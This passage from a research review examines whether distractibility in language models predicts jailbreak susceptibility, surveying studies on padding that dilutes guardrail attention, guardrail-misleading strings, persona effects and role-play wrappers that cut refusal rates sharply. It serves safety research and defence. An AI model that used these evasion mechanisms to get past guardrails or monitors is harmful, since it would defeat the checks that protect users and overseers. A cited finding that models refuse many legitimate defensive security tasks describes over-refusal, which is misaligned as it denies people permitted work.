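They then made the injected thought harmful, using 200 requests from HarmBench and ten short texts that encouraged compliance. In one version of the attack, the user asked a harmless question and the harmful request appeared in the model's reasoning. The smallest model in each family gave the fewest harmful answers and was the most likely to return to the harmless question. In the other version, the harmful request and nearly the same encouraging text came in the user's message. The trend in the R1-Distill models reversed, and the larger ones resisted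 better.

The first result supports the trait claim less than it seems to, because its two tests measure almost the same thing. The models that were worse at dropping a thought about photosynthesis were also worse at dropping a harmful one. But Yang and colleagues counted an attack as failed if the model refused or if it answered the harmless question, and a model that answers the harmless question has resisted distraction.

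The second result, from an ordinary jailbreak, goes against the trait claim. The larger R1-Distill models were more easily distracted by short injected thoughts, yet harder to jailbreak through the user's message. This evidence still comes from only one family of five models. The study also didn't measure how well these models ignore irrelevant sentences in a user's message, which would be a more natural comparison for that attack. Models may well treat text in their own reasoning differently, since their training rewards them for continuing a line of reasoning.

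### Capability and the developer's safety training

General capability could affect both distractibility and jailbreak safety, so comparisons across models should consider how capability relates to jailbreak safety. Wang and colleagues measured capability with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They measured jailbreak safety with 50 harmful requests under three published jailbreak templates. A single role-play template would not have been enough to tell the models apart, because 11 of the 22 refused every request under it.

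The correlation between capability and jailbreak safety was +0.08 across 21 models and +0.34 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.60) across a set of 41 models from 12 developers. The difference between the two correlations may be due to chance, because its interval includes zero.

The developer mattered more. Among the more capable models, jailbreak safety ran from 0.45 to 0.99 on a scale where 1 is safest. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found a developer effect of 0.57, roughly the share of the remaining variation in safety ranks associated with who made the model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a similar pattern from a large public competition. Attack success ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and correlated only weakly with GPQA scores (−0.31, p = 0.3).

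Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open-weight systems and found that jailbreaks affected the smaller ones more on average. Their resilience gap is like the jailbreak effect, but it measures the fall in the share of safe responses instead of refusals when a jailbreak is added. Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65% on average, a gap of 7.57 points. The three systems of 31 billion parameters or fewer had a mean gap of about 21 points. Three of the five larger systems had negative gaps, so they responded more safely to the attacks than to the plain requests. They may have recognised the look of a jailbreak or failed to understand the transformed request. Maple and colleagues also raise the possibility that the automated judges made errors.

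These patterns make a simple correlation between distractibility and jailbreak susceptibility hard to interpret, because it could just reflect how capable the models are and how carefully their developers trained them.

### How much of a correlation capability can explain

An invented example shows the size of the problem. Suppose a researcher scores many models on resistance to distraction ($D$), resistance to jailbreaks ($J$) and capability ($C$), with higher scores always better. $D$ and $J$ correlate at 0.5, which looks like strong support for the trait claim. But $D$ correlates with capability at 0.7, and $J$ does so at 0.6. The partial correlation, which removes the part that capability explains, is

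$$r_{DJ \cdot C} = \frac{r_{DJ} - r_{DC}\, r_{JC}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{DC}^2)(1 - r_{JC}^2)}} = \frac{0.5 - 0.7 \times 0.6}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.49)(1 - 0.36)}} \approx 0.14$$

Capability alone would produce a correlation of 0.42, so most of the 0.5 correlation does not come from a shared trait. The partial correlation of 0.14 is correct only if capability is measured perfectly. If a fifth of the variance in the capability scores were noise, adjusting for them would remove too little of capability's effect, and the same models would give a partial correlation of about 0.25.

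Capability can also hide a real link between $D$ and $J$. Suppose $D$ still correlates with capability at 0.7, but more capable models are slightly easier to jailbreak, so that $J$ correlates with capability at −0.3. A raw correlation of zero between $D$ and $J$ would then become a partial correlation of about 0.31 after controlling for capability. This is realistic for some attacks. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found that small language models with higher MMLU scores were better at refusing direct harmful requests but more vulnerable to some attacks that disguise the request.

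Small samples also make these correlations unreliable. To be significant at the 5% level, a correlation has to reach about 0.75 with seven models, but only about 0.31 with 41. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.64 between model size and attack success across seven models, with a p-value of 0.12. Wang and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.64, between two safety benchmarks in their first seven models, and took it for a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from those 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

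Comparing models this way can reveal a shared trait when it is strong. AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks, correlated with jailbreak safety at +0.72 across 19 models after adjustment for capability. A high correlation is unsurprising because both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, but the 95% interval is very wide, from +0.17 to +0.97. A link between distractibility and jailbreaks would probably be weaker and need many more models to detect.

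### Whether jailbreaks work by overloading the model

Distractibility and vulnerability to jailbreaks might be linked because elaborate prompts use up a model's capacity, leaving too little for judging whether the request is harmful. *Path Drift in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) makes this argument, and found that long, complicated prompts cut the refusal rate from 29.23% to 0.58% in a 32-billion-parameter model and from 21.54% to 4.04% in a 14-billion-parameter one. If the argument is right, a jailbroken model should also perform worse on the harmful task itself.

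Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, measured that loss in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026). They applied 28 jailbreaks to harmless questions from five benchmarks, mostly in biology. For each jailbreak they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five Claude models, lost an average of 33.1% of the accuracy it had without a jailbreak. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% at maximum thinking effort.

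Some of the results fit the overload idea. Jailbreaks that added more tokens tended to reduce performance more, with a rank correlation of 0.69, and this also held among the nine jailbreaks that used no cipher. The loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, the benchmark that depended most on reasoning, and 12.0% on the one that depended least on it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the wrapper may take up capacity the model needs for the question, but they did not test this.

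Much of Haiku's loss in accuracy comes simply from failing to decode the question. Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 hide the text in a cipher, and in a check of transcripts from three models, success at decoding correlated with accuracy at 0.79. A model that cannot read a question will get it wrong even if it has capacity to spare. Jailbreaks that rely on role-play or injected instructions lowered accuracy by less than 10% for Sonnet 4 and the stronger models. Most jailbreaks therefore left Opus 4.6 plenty of capacity for answering questions, so general overload is a poor explanation for any of those that succeeded.

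The study's most effective attack is even harder to explain by overload. It adds a string of text that misleads the guardrail models around Claude, and it got past them 92–100% of the time while lowering Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 2%. Zhu and colleagues think the main model ignores the string and answers the question. If so, this attack depends on the main model being hard to distract.

However, the study does not fully rule out overload. Zhu and colleagues measured lost accuracy separately from whether each jailbreak overcame a refusal, and most of the 28 jailbreaks do not defeat Anthropic's current safeguards. Refusal might also fail under a lighter load than exam performance does. Grok 4 Fast began to refuse less often at about a tenth of the padding that worsened its performance on benign tasks.

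### Whether susceptibility is a stable property of a model

A model's distractibility and its susceptibility to jailbreaks can correlate only if both are reasonably stable. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how much jailbreak susceptibility changes with a persona unrelated to safety. They put a description of one of the "Big Five" personality traits in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, of seven open chat models. They prepared each attack without a persona, then reused it unchanged with one.

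Without an attack, no persona led to any harmful answers. With an attack, a persona raised the success rate in at least one case for 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack. The table gives the success rates, in percent, for one of the three attacks.

| Model | No persona | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2 | 14 | 58 | 16 | 10 | 44 |
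| Llama-2-13B | 14 | 38 | 14 | 18 | 6 | 22 |
| Llama-3-8B | 88 | 84 | 76 | 80 | 72 | 72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90 | 82 | 86 | 38 | 52 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92 | 96 | 90 | 94 | 96 | 92 |
| Mistral-7B | 98 | 100 | 92 | 96 | 98 | 98 |
| Vicuna-7B | 96 | 98 | 94 | 96 | 96 | 96 |

Conscientiousness raised the success rate against Llama-2-7B by 56 points but did not change it for Llama-2-13B. Extraversion cut the rate against Llama-3.1-8B by 52 points. The effects also depended on the attack. Conscientiousness raised the rate for Llama-2-7B by 4 points under one of the other two attacks and did not change it under the other. Under one of these two attacks, a persona lowered the rate for Llama-3.1-8B from 54% to 2%.

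The personas have consistent effects rather than adding random noise. When Park and colleagues rewrote each persona description ten times for Llama-2-13B and one attack, the five traits kept the same order from most to least harmful. Everyday roles also changed success rates. Among 15 popular role prompts, a philosophy tutor raised the rate by 50 points from a baseline of 14%, and a performance engineer lowered it by 10 points.

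Park and colleagues conclude that robustness is fragile, but their table also shows considerable stability. About 88% of the variation in it lies between models and only 12% between personas within a model. That split overstates the stability, since three of the models are so close to 100% that a persona can hardly change them. Still, Llama-2 models resisted this attack far better than Qwen, Mistral or Vicuna under every persona. Only a coarse ranking of models seems to survive a change of persona, since Llama-2-7B was the safer of the two Llama-2 models with no persona but much the less safe with a conscientious one.

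The personas are irrelevant context in the broad sense, because none of them should change whether a model refuses. Their effect on refusals therefore roughly measures how distractible a model is when deciding whether to refuse. The models that this attack broke most often were also the least affected by personas, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the trait claim were true. But this pattern is weak evidence because so many scores are near the ceiling.

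In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) separate a model's overall susceptibility from the particular prompts that break it. They pretrained models of 1 billion parameters on 25 different datasets, with three runs per dataset that differed only in random seed. They then made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same examples in a different order, for 150 models in all. They recorded how often each one failed to refuse on 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

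Two models from the same pretraining run were jailbroken on almost the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 for two runs on the same data and 0.779 for runs on different data. The data accounted for 49% of the variation in how often models were jailbroken overall, the pretraining run for 32% and the order of the safety examples for 19%. About half of the variation in susceptibility therefore came from chance events in training, with the data and safety method unchanged. A correlation based on one copy of each model would include all of that chance variation.

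There is some evidence for a different general trait. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), Helm, Liu and Yang compared 82 models from 24 providers by the content of their replies. They converted each reply into a vector, placed models with similar replies close together, and predicted each model's attack success rate from its five nearest neighbours. Replies to harmless prompts predicted the rate about as well as replies to the median category of harmful prompts. They infer that models have a "general behavioral posture".

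That finding makes it plausible that an ordinary test could help predict a safety problem, but it doesn't show that the prediction depends on distractibility. Models from one provider tend to answer similarly and to have had similar safety training, so replies to harmless prompts may mostly reveal a model's family. Predicting the average for a model's provider was a strong baseline, although Helm and colleagues' method beat it for most categories. Their harmless prompts also came from a collection of adversarial conversations, so they were not typical requests.

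### What an adequate study would need

The weaker the link between distractibility and ease of jailbreaking, the more models a study needs to detect it. A study needs about 86 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.3, and about 400 for the 0.14 in the invented example. Models from the same developer are not independent, so a real study would need more, and its analysis should compare models within each developer as well as across all of them.

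A study should measure distractibility on ordinary tasks in which only the irrelevant material changes. *CogniLoad* (2025), a benchmark of logic puzzles tested on 22 models, allows this because it varies the density of distractors separately from a puzzle's length and difficulty. The study should then add the same neutral text to plain harmful requests and measure how much the refusal rate falls. It should score role-play, nesting and other wrappers separately, and average each score over several system prompts because a persona can change the results considerably. It should also grade how harmful the answers are, so that models that give confused answers aren't counted as dangerous.

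Noise in the scores makes any real correlation look smaller. Chang and colleagues deal with this by splitting each model's responses in half and checking how well the halves agree, which gives a reliability $\rho$ for each set of scores. The corrected correlation is

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\rho_D\, \rho_J}}$$

If distractibility and ease of jailbreaking were each measured with a reliability of 0.7, a true correlation of 0.4 between them would appear as 0.28. Correcting for reliability removes the noise from sampling a model's responses, but not the chance differences between training runs.

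A useful control is a second ordinary weakness, such as errors on long sums with no distractors. If the trait claim is right, distractibility should predict jailbreak susceptibility better than that weakness does, even among equally capable models from the same developer. A partial correlation between distractibility and jailbreak susceptibility near zero, with an interval narrow enough to exclude 0.3, would count strongly against the claim.

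Part of this study would take little work to run now. Chang and colleagues have released their models and the jailbreak results for each prompt, so only the distraction scores are missing. Every model had the same safety data and method, which removes the developer as a confounder. With the 75 pretraining runs as the independent units, the study could detect a partial correlation as small as about 0.32. The tasks would have to be easy, because if a model of 1 billion parameters fails a task without distracting text, adding the text can't measurably lower its accuracy.

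## What attention measurements show about padding

Padding can lower accuracy, refusal or both, but those results don't show what happens inside the model. The most obvious explanation is attention dilution. If dilution causes the drop in refusal, attention to the harmful request should fall as padding grows, and the model's recognition of harm should fall with it. Restoring that attention should also restore refusal.

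### How fast the softmax dilutes attention

Take one attention head, and suppose that a request has $n$ tokens, each scoring $s$ higher than each of the $m$ other tokens in the prompt. The request's share of the attention is then

$$p = \frac{n e^{s}}{n e^{s} + m}, \qquad \text{which is the same as} \qquad \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = s + \ln\frac{n}{m}$$

Twenty tokens that score 3 above the rest have a combined weight of $20e^3$, or about 402. They receive about 67% of the attention when there are 200 other tokens, whose combined weight is 200, and about 2% when there are 20,000. In the second form of the equation, having 100 times as many other tokens lowers the right-hand side by $\ln 100$, about 4.6, so a model would have to increase the score gap from 3 to about 7.6 to keep the share at 67%.

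If the added text only repeats the request, $n$ grows with the prompt and the share does not fall. Researchers can use such copies to separate the effects of dilution and length.

The equation also suggests a remedy called sharpening, which divides every score by a temperature $T$ below 1 before the softmax, widening the gap to $s/T$. A temperature of 0.4 would widen a gap of 3 to 7.5, almost enough to offset the hundredfold increase. But sharpening shifts attention towards whichever tokens already score highest, so if the padding outscored the request, the request would receive even less attention.

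The equation treats all padding tokens alike and ignores their position, so only measurements can show how well it describes real models.

### Guardrail models on long inputs

The fullest measurements come from guardrail models. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) took short safe and unsafe texts from 17 safety benchmarks and inserted them into passages from English Wikipedia. They discarded any passage that a guardrail flagged without the inserted text. The inputs ran from 256 to 32,768 words, with the short text at one of five positions. They report results for 15 guardrails, counting two of the 13 models twice because each appears in both a strict and a loose mode.

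The main measure is unsafe recall, the share of unsafe texts that a guardrail flags. Averaged over the 13 models, it fell from 76.0% at 256 words to 25.1% at 32,768. When Chen and colleagues filled the same lengths with copies of the unsafe text, which removes the dilution, recall fell much less, from 85.4% to 67.5%.

The loss was therefore 50.9 percentage points with harmless filler and 17.9 with added length but no dilution, which suggests that dilution accounts for about two thirds of the loss from filler. This split is rough because it assumes that the effects of length and dilution are additive, and that a guardrail treats a text repeated hundreds of times like any other long input.

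The models differed widely. The table gives recall in percent for six of them.

| Guardrail | Unsafe, 256 words | Unsafe, 4,096 words | Unsafe, 32,768 words | Safe, 256 words | Safe, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7 | 81.3 | 68.9 | 81.1 | 79.9 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9 | 87.0 | 50.3 | 67.2 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.9 | 80.0 | 33.5 | 84.8 | 95.3 |
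| NemotronGuardV2-8B | 64.4 | 17.1 | 25.1 | 92.1 | 85.0 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.1 | 25.9 | 14.5 | 92.1 | 98.3 |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4 | 13.7 | 0.1 | 83.8 | 56.9 |

GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B lost almost no detection performance by 4,096 words, so dilution on that scale does not necessarily ruin detection. NemotronGuardV2-8B did slightly better at the longest length than at 4,096 words, which the softmax equation does not predict. WildGuard-7B's collapse is partly a formatting failure, because about 40% of its outputs at the longest length contained no readable verdict, and Chen and colleagues counted those as wrong.

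Recall on safe texts fell by only 1.3 points on average. Chen and colleagues conclude that long inputs mainly weaken the detection of unsafe content. However, we would expect this asymmetry from any guardrail that overlooks the short text. Because the filler is harmless, the guardrail labels the input safe, which is wrong only when the short text is unsafe.

Guardrails also found unsafe text more easily at the start or end of an input than in the middle. In prompts, this gap grew from 6.7 points at 256 words to 30.9 points at 16,384. The simple equation cannot explain the gap because it has no term for position.

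Filler on the same topic as the unsafe text did 1.7 to 4.5 points less damage than random filler. But in Shi and colleagues' arithmetic problems, on-topic sentences did the most damage. The tasks may explain the difference. A model may wrongly use a related number in its calculation, whereas Chen and colleagues suggest that related text keeps a guardrail sensitive to the risky subject. Real chats, code and Chinese text also lowered recall, by 33 to 41 points on average in six guardrails.

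### From attention to the verdict

Chen and colleagues checked whether attention in those six guardrails changed in the same way as recall. They measured attention to the unsafe text from the last input token, where the model produces its verdict. Averaged over all heads and layers, that attention fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 as the filler grew from 256 to 32,768 words. When copies of the unsafe text made up the whole input, attention to it rose.

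They also measured the logit for "unsafe" minus the logit for "safe". This margin shrank in all six models as the filler grew, and in several of them it fell below zero for many unsafe inputs. The margins did not generally shrink with repeated text.

Attention to the unsafe text fell only three- to fivefold as the input grew 128 times longer. The equation is consistent with this if much of that attention comes from heads with a large score gap. For example, if a 100-word text has a gap of 4.6, its share of a head's attention falls from about 98% to 23% over that range, roughly a fourfold drop. The measurements support this explanation, since 5% of the heads supplied between 28% and 52% of the attention to the unsafe text, depending on the model.

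Attention, margin and recall would all fall with length even if none of them affected the others. Chen and colleagues therefore computed partial correlations that control for length across the 48 combinations of six models and eight lengths. The correlation was 0.65 between attention and margin, 0.83 between margin and recall, and 0.56 between attention and recall.

These figures are weaker evidence than they appear because the 48 points come from only six models. After removing the effect of length, much of the remaining variation is between models. A well-trained guardrail may attend more to unsafe text and also have better recall, without the first causing the second. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations do not establish strict causality.

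### Restoring the lost attention

Changing what a model attends to is a better test of cause. In inputs of 8,192 to 32,768 words, Chen and colleagues let the six guardrails see only the unsafe text and the fixed template around the input. Recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they replaced the unsafe text with the same amount of random filler, the guardrails flagged only 24.0% of the inputs, so shortening the input does not improve detection by itself. This result also suggests that some of the original detections were false alarms, since the guardrails flagged these inputs without seeing the unsafe text.

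This experiment shows that the filler causes the failure, but not that it does so by drawing attention away, because hiding the filler also removes any effect its content had on the verdict.

A second experiment changed only the attention weights. Chen and colleagues picked the 5% of heads in each model that most consistently favoured the unsafe text over the filler. In those heads, they multiplied the last token's attention to the unsafe text and rescaled the weights to add up to 1. Recall rose by 1.5 points when they doubled this attention, 3.8 points when they multiplied it by four, and 6.4 points when they multiplied it by eight. The same changes in randomly chosen heads lowered recall by 0.1 to 0.3 points.

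Attention in those heads therefore affects the verdict, but the largest boost recovered less than a third of what hiding the filler recovered. The rest of the damage could come from the other heads. It could also arise at earlier tokens, because each token's representation depends on the tokens before it, and the experiment changed only the last token's attention.

The selected heads do not seem to be specific to safety. Chen and colleagues compared each guardrail with the general model it was built from. Heads ranked similarly in both models by their attention to the unsafe text, with correlations of about 0.75 to 0.96. Guardrail training had mostly strengthened heads that already picked out this text. This fits the idea that safety judgements and ordinary answers both depend on a general ability to find the relevant passage, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether the same heads help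 with ordinary questions.

They also tried two remedies that need no retraining. One splits the input into chunks of 64 to 512 words and flags the whole input if the guardrail flags any chunk. The other sharpens the attention of the selected heads. Both use settings that depend on the length of the input. The six guardrails' average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 64.9 without a remedy, 76.4 with sharpening and 82.0 with chunking.

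Chunking probably works better because it removes most of the filler instead of outweighing it. It also raised the guardrails' false positive rate from 16.9% to 29.4%, since every chunk is another chance for a false alarm.

All of these models are classifiers, not assistants that refuse requests. A guardrail classifier that fails to detect an unsafe text lets it through, but an assistant has to process a harmful request to fulfil it. Dilution would therefore make an assistant more dangerous only if it weakened the assistant's recognition of harm while leaving it able to understand and carry out the request.

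The padded agent tasks of Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that this can happen, as with Grok 4 Fast at moderate lengths, but often does not. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) found that in reasoning models, long stretches of harmless reasoning weaken the internal activity associated with refusal.

### Attention can fall without extra length

A harmful request can also lose attention while the prompt stays the same length. In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) studied four open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Gemma2, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral), using 100 harmful requests and an automated attack that optimises a fixed number of added tokens. As the attack proceeded, they measured the last token's attention to the request as a fraction of its attention to the request with no tokens added.

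In Gemma2, the median of this fraction across heads fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3 during optimisation. The other three models showed the same pattern. Dilution can explain the initial loss, from 1 to 0.8, because the attack had added tokens. The later loss must have come from changes in the scores, because the number of tokens stayed the same during optimisation.

The equation puts both kinds of loss on the same scale. If the request's share of a head's attention fell from 16% to 6%, the change in scores had the same effect as tripling the number of other tokens. A short, well-chosen text can therefore take as much attention as a much longer neutral one.

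Hu and colleagues found similar losses of attention under two other families of jailbreak, one that rewrites the prompt and one that supplies examples of compliance. They replaced varying amounts of each wrapper with a meaningless placeholder. The more of the wrapper they left intact, the more often the attack succeeded and the less attention the request received. But replacing the wrapper also removes its instructions and examples, which could both lead the model to comply and draw its attention away from the request. The loss of attention may therefore not cause the compliance.

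Hu and colleagues' defence sharpened the models' attention within the user's prompt. They tested it on jailbreaks that had already worked, so the attack success rate without the defence was 100%. They also measured the quality of ordinary replies by how often a GPT-4 judge preferred them to an older OpenAI model's.

| Model | Attack success with sharpening | Quality without sharpening | Quality with sharpening |
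|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 79.5% | 78.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 79.1% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 86.8% | 84.4% |
| Gemma2-9B | 28% | 87.1% | 84.4% |

Some of the drop in attack success may be chance, because a jailbreak that worked once can fail when the model generates a new reply. A second test avoids this problem by running the automated attack from scratch against the sharpened models. The average success rate was 42% without sharpening, 34% at a temperature of 0.4 and 23% at 0.2. The weaker models benefited most. Qwen2.5's rate fell from 63% to 11% at the lowest temperature, while Llama 3.1's fell only from 11% to 9%. Low temperatures also made ordinary replies worse.

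The jailbreaks may have worked by drawing attention away from the request, and sharpening may have restored it. Hu and colleagues point out that sharpening may instead concentrate attention on the wrapper, so that the model misses the harmful request and writes something harmless. In that case, the defence works by making the model more distracted. The jailbreak success rate would fall under either explanation, but the request's share of attention would rise under the first and fall under the second.

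### Safeguards that do not have to be looked up

A system prompt that tells a model to be safe is also text in the context, so padding should be able to dilute it. A safeguard that acts on every token should be less exposed. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, compared the two, mainly in Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. The simplest of their every-token safeguards adds a refusal direction $v$ to the residual stream $h_t$ at each position $t$:

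$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \alpha v$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. The last token receives the full push however long the prompt is, so no attention head needs to attend to an instruction thousands of tokens back.

Lowet and Kurzeja's other safeguards are adapters, small sets of extra parameters that also act at every position. They trained the adapters on stories and advice dialogues based on Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. The training data contained no harmful requests or jailbreaks.

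The padding test inserted up to 65,536 tokens from a 1908 book on the history of the horse between the system prompt and a jailbreak. Without padding, a system prompt focused on safety raised the share of failed attacks by about 20 percentage points, and one that summarised Anthropic's document raised it by 43. The benefit of these prompts shrank as the padding grew. At long lengths, the model resisted the jailbreak less often with a system prompt than without one. The refusal direction and the adapters remained effective throughout.

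Dilution explains only part of this result. If padding only diluted the system prompt, the prompt's benefit would shrink towards zero instead of turning into a disadvantage. Qwen3.5-4B also uses ordinary softmax attention in only one layer out of four. The equation does not apply to the other layers, which use linear attention, a method that needs less compute. Moving the system prompt to the end of the padding would show whether its distance from the jailbreak is the problem.

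Without any safeguard, the share of attacks that failed rose from 44.8% with no padding to 52.5% with 8,192 tokens, then fell to 50.6% with 16,384, 45.9% with 32,768 and 35.9% with 65,536. The same book therefore made the model safer at moderate lengths and less safe at the longest. The early rise resembles Gemini 2.5 Pro's extra refusals in Lee and colleagues' experiment, and here too the padding may have disrupted the wrapper. These results come from only one jailbreak family and one small model, so the turning point may be very different elsewhere.

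At the strengths that Lowet and Kurzeja used, applying the refusal direction or their best adapters at every position also raised refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 points. The benefits were somewhat smaller and less consistent in three other model families.

Detectors that read a model's activations face their own form of dilution. Such a detector can give each token $t$ a harm score $s_t$, but it then has to combine the scores into one verdict. If it takes a plain average, harmless tokens pull the result down. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, use an average that gives more weight to tokens with higher harm scores:

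$$s_{\text{pool}} = \sum_t \frac{e^{\tau s_t}}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}}\, s_t$$

The constant $\tau$ controls how much extra weight high scores get. Suppose 20 harmful tokens score 4 each, every harmless token scores −4, and the detector fires when the combined score is above zero. A plain average stops firing once there are more than 20 harmless tokens. With $\tau = 1$, the harm-weighted average keeps firing until there are about 60,000.

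In Bosco and Srinivasan's tests, the detector still fired after they added 256 harmless sentences. Enough padding would defeat it because its weights are a softmax, although Bosco and Srinivasan call the method invariant to dilution. A larger $\tau$ increases the amount of padding needed, but it also lets a few wrongly scored tokens set off the detector.

### Why attention weights are not enough

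A head's output depends on the value vectors as well as the attention weights. A token with 2% of the attention and a value vector of length 50 contributes a vector of length 1, while a token with 60% of the attention and a value vector of length 1 contributes a vector of length 0.6. A request can therefore lose most of its attention and still dominate the head's output. Averages over all heads are even less informative, because refusal may depend on a few heads whose attention has barely changed.

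Failures under repetition show that long inputs also do harm in other ways. Chen and colleagues write at one point that repeated text causes no drop in recall, but their average recall fell by 17.9 points. Attention to the unsafe text had risen at the longest length in the six guardrails they examined, so lost attention explains the drop poorly. They suggest that the drop comes from the limits of the models' context windows and from positions beyond those seen in training. In *Overflip*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that repetition changed some verdicts from malicious to benign in five of nine small guardrail models, while attention became more concentrated instead of more spread out.

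Long inputs can also lead a guardrail to perform a different task. YuFeng-XGuard-8B, one of Chen and colleagues' guardrails, flagged only 10.6% of prompts full of examples of compliance. In 88.1% of cases it gave no valid verdict, because it had started to follow the pattern of the examples. The model had treated the examples as relevant, but an attention measurement could easily record this as lost focus on the harmful request.

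Jailbreaks also work on models that have no attention. Falcon-Mamba-7B uses a running state to carry information from token to token. Bosco and Srinivasan found that role-play succeeded against it on 81.5% of harmful requests and fictional framing on 87.0%. The model also has a refusal direction. When they removed a direction translated from a Llama model's activations, Falcon-Mamba's rate of unsafe replies to plain harmful requests rose from 10.5% to 44.0%. Since a model can refuse, and fail to refuse, without softmax attention, attention dilution can't be a general explanation of jailbreaks. This doesn't rule out distraction, because a running state can also lose track of earlier text.

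The decisive experiment for padding in ordinary assistants would start with a plain harmful request and add neutral text until the model refuses less often but can still do the task. Researchers would then restore the request's share of attention to its value in the unpadded prompt, with the padding still in place. If dilution is the cause, refusals should return, and the same change in randomly chosen attention heads should have little effect. If refusals don't return, the padding must be weakening them in some other way, even if the attention measurements matched the softmax equation exactly.

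## Why role-play and nested scenarios lower refusal

The main objection to calling role-play jailbreaks a kind of distraction is that the role-play is relevant to the request, and models are usually right to follow it. Unlike neutral padding, a persona is an instruction. If a user asks for an answer in the voice of a retired sea captain, a model that ignores the persona has made a mistake.

The reply to this objection is that text can be relevant to one decision and irrelevant to another. A bank clerk who switches to French at a customer's request should still check the customer's identity. Likewise, the captain should change the model's vocabulary, but not whether it gives out dangerous instructions. On this view, a role-play jailbreak is a failure to ignore the frame when deciding whether to refuse. This failure is more selective than the one in the arithmetic problems, where the age of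 Claire's father should not affect anything.

### When context should change the decision

The surrounding text should sometimes affect whether a model helps, because it can change what the reply would provide. For example, a novelist may want a tense scene, not a protocol. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by rewriting refused requests for usable content as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models did not refuse the rewritten requests, so they were not simply reacting to the topic.

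Context can also change how likely misuse is. If a user makes some claim about who they are, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{good use} \mid \text{claim})}{P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{claim})} = \frac{P(\text{good use})}{P(\text{misuse})} \times \frac{P(\text{claim} \mid \text{good use})}{P(\text{claim} \mid \text{misuse})}$$

Anyone can type that they are a security researcher, so the last factor may be close to 1, in which case the claim should change little. A system prompt a hospital wrote for its own staff is harder to fake and should count for more. A persona for the model is weaker evidence than either because it describes the character giving the reply rather than the person who will read it.

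A model that ignored all such context would refuse too much. Cyber-defenders, for example, have to discuss attacks, so their requests can look harmful out of context. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that models refused 43.8% of legitimate system-hardening tasks and 34.3% of malware-analysis tasks, but no log-analysis tasks. Refusals correlated more with a task's similarity in meaning to harmful content than with particular keywords.

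A frame is therefore irrelevant to refusal when it changes neither what the reply would provide nor the risk of misuse. Most personas are irrelevant in this sense. Some scenarios change one or both, so it is wrong to call them distractions.

Even a persona that passes the test can affect the model through its meaning, not just by distracting it. *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026) gave models social roles such as mother or judge, along with role-based critics that revised the answers. On a jailbreak benchmark, DeepSeek-V3's rate of unsafe outputs fell from 81.4% to 3.6%. The critics probably account for some of the drop, but a wrapper that worked only by taking up attention would be unlikely to make a model safer. However, in the moral dilemmas of *RoleCDE* (2026), models playing a role tended to fall back on their trained values when the role's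 values conflicted with them.

### The safety-relay study

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) give the most detailed account of what role-play changes inside a model. They took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, both safety benchmarks, and wrote a benign twin for each, with the same topic, grammatical form and type of output but without the harmful goal. For example, a request about getting into a stranger's email account could have a twin about recovering one's own.

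They then put both versions into four wrappers, which presented the request as part of an academic threat analysis, a military briefing, a security exercise or a historical case study. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused. The wrapped figures are averages over the four wrappers.

| Model | AdvBench, clean | AdvBench, wrapped | HarmBench, clean | HarmBench, wrapped |
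|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.9 | 5.9 | 54.2 | 10.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7 | 4.2 | 41.0 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.5 | 5.7 | 49.5 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99.4 | 0.0 | 69.8 | 0.0 |

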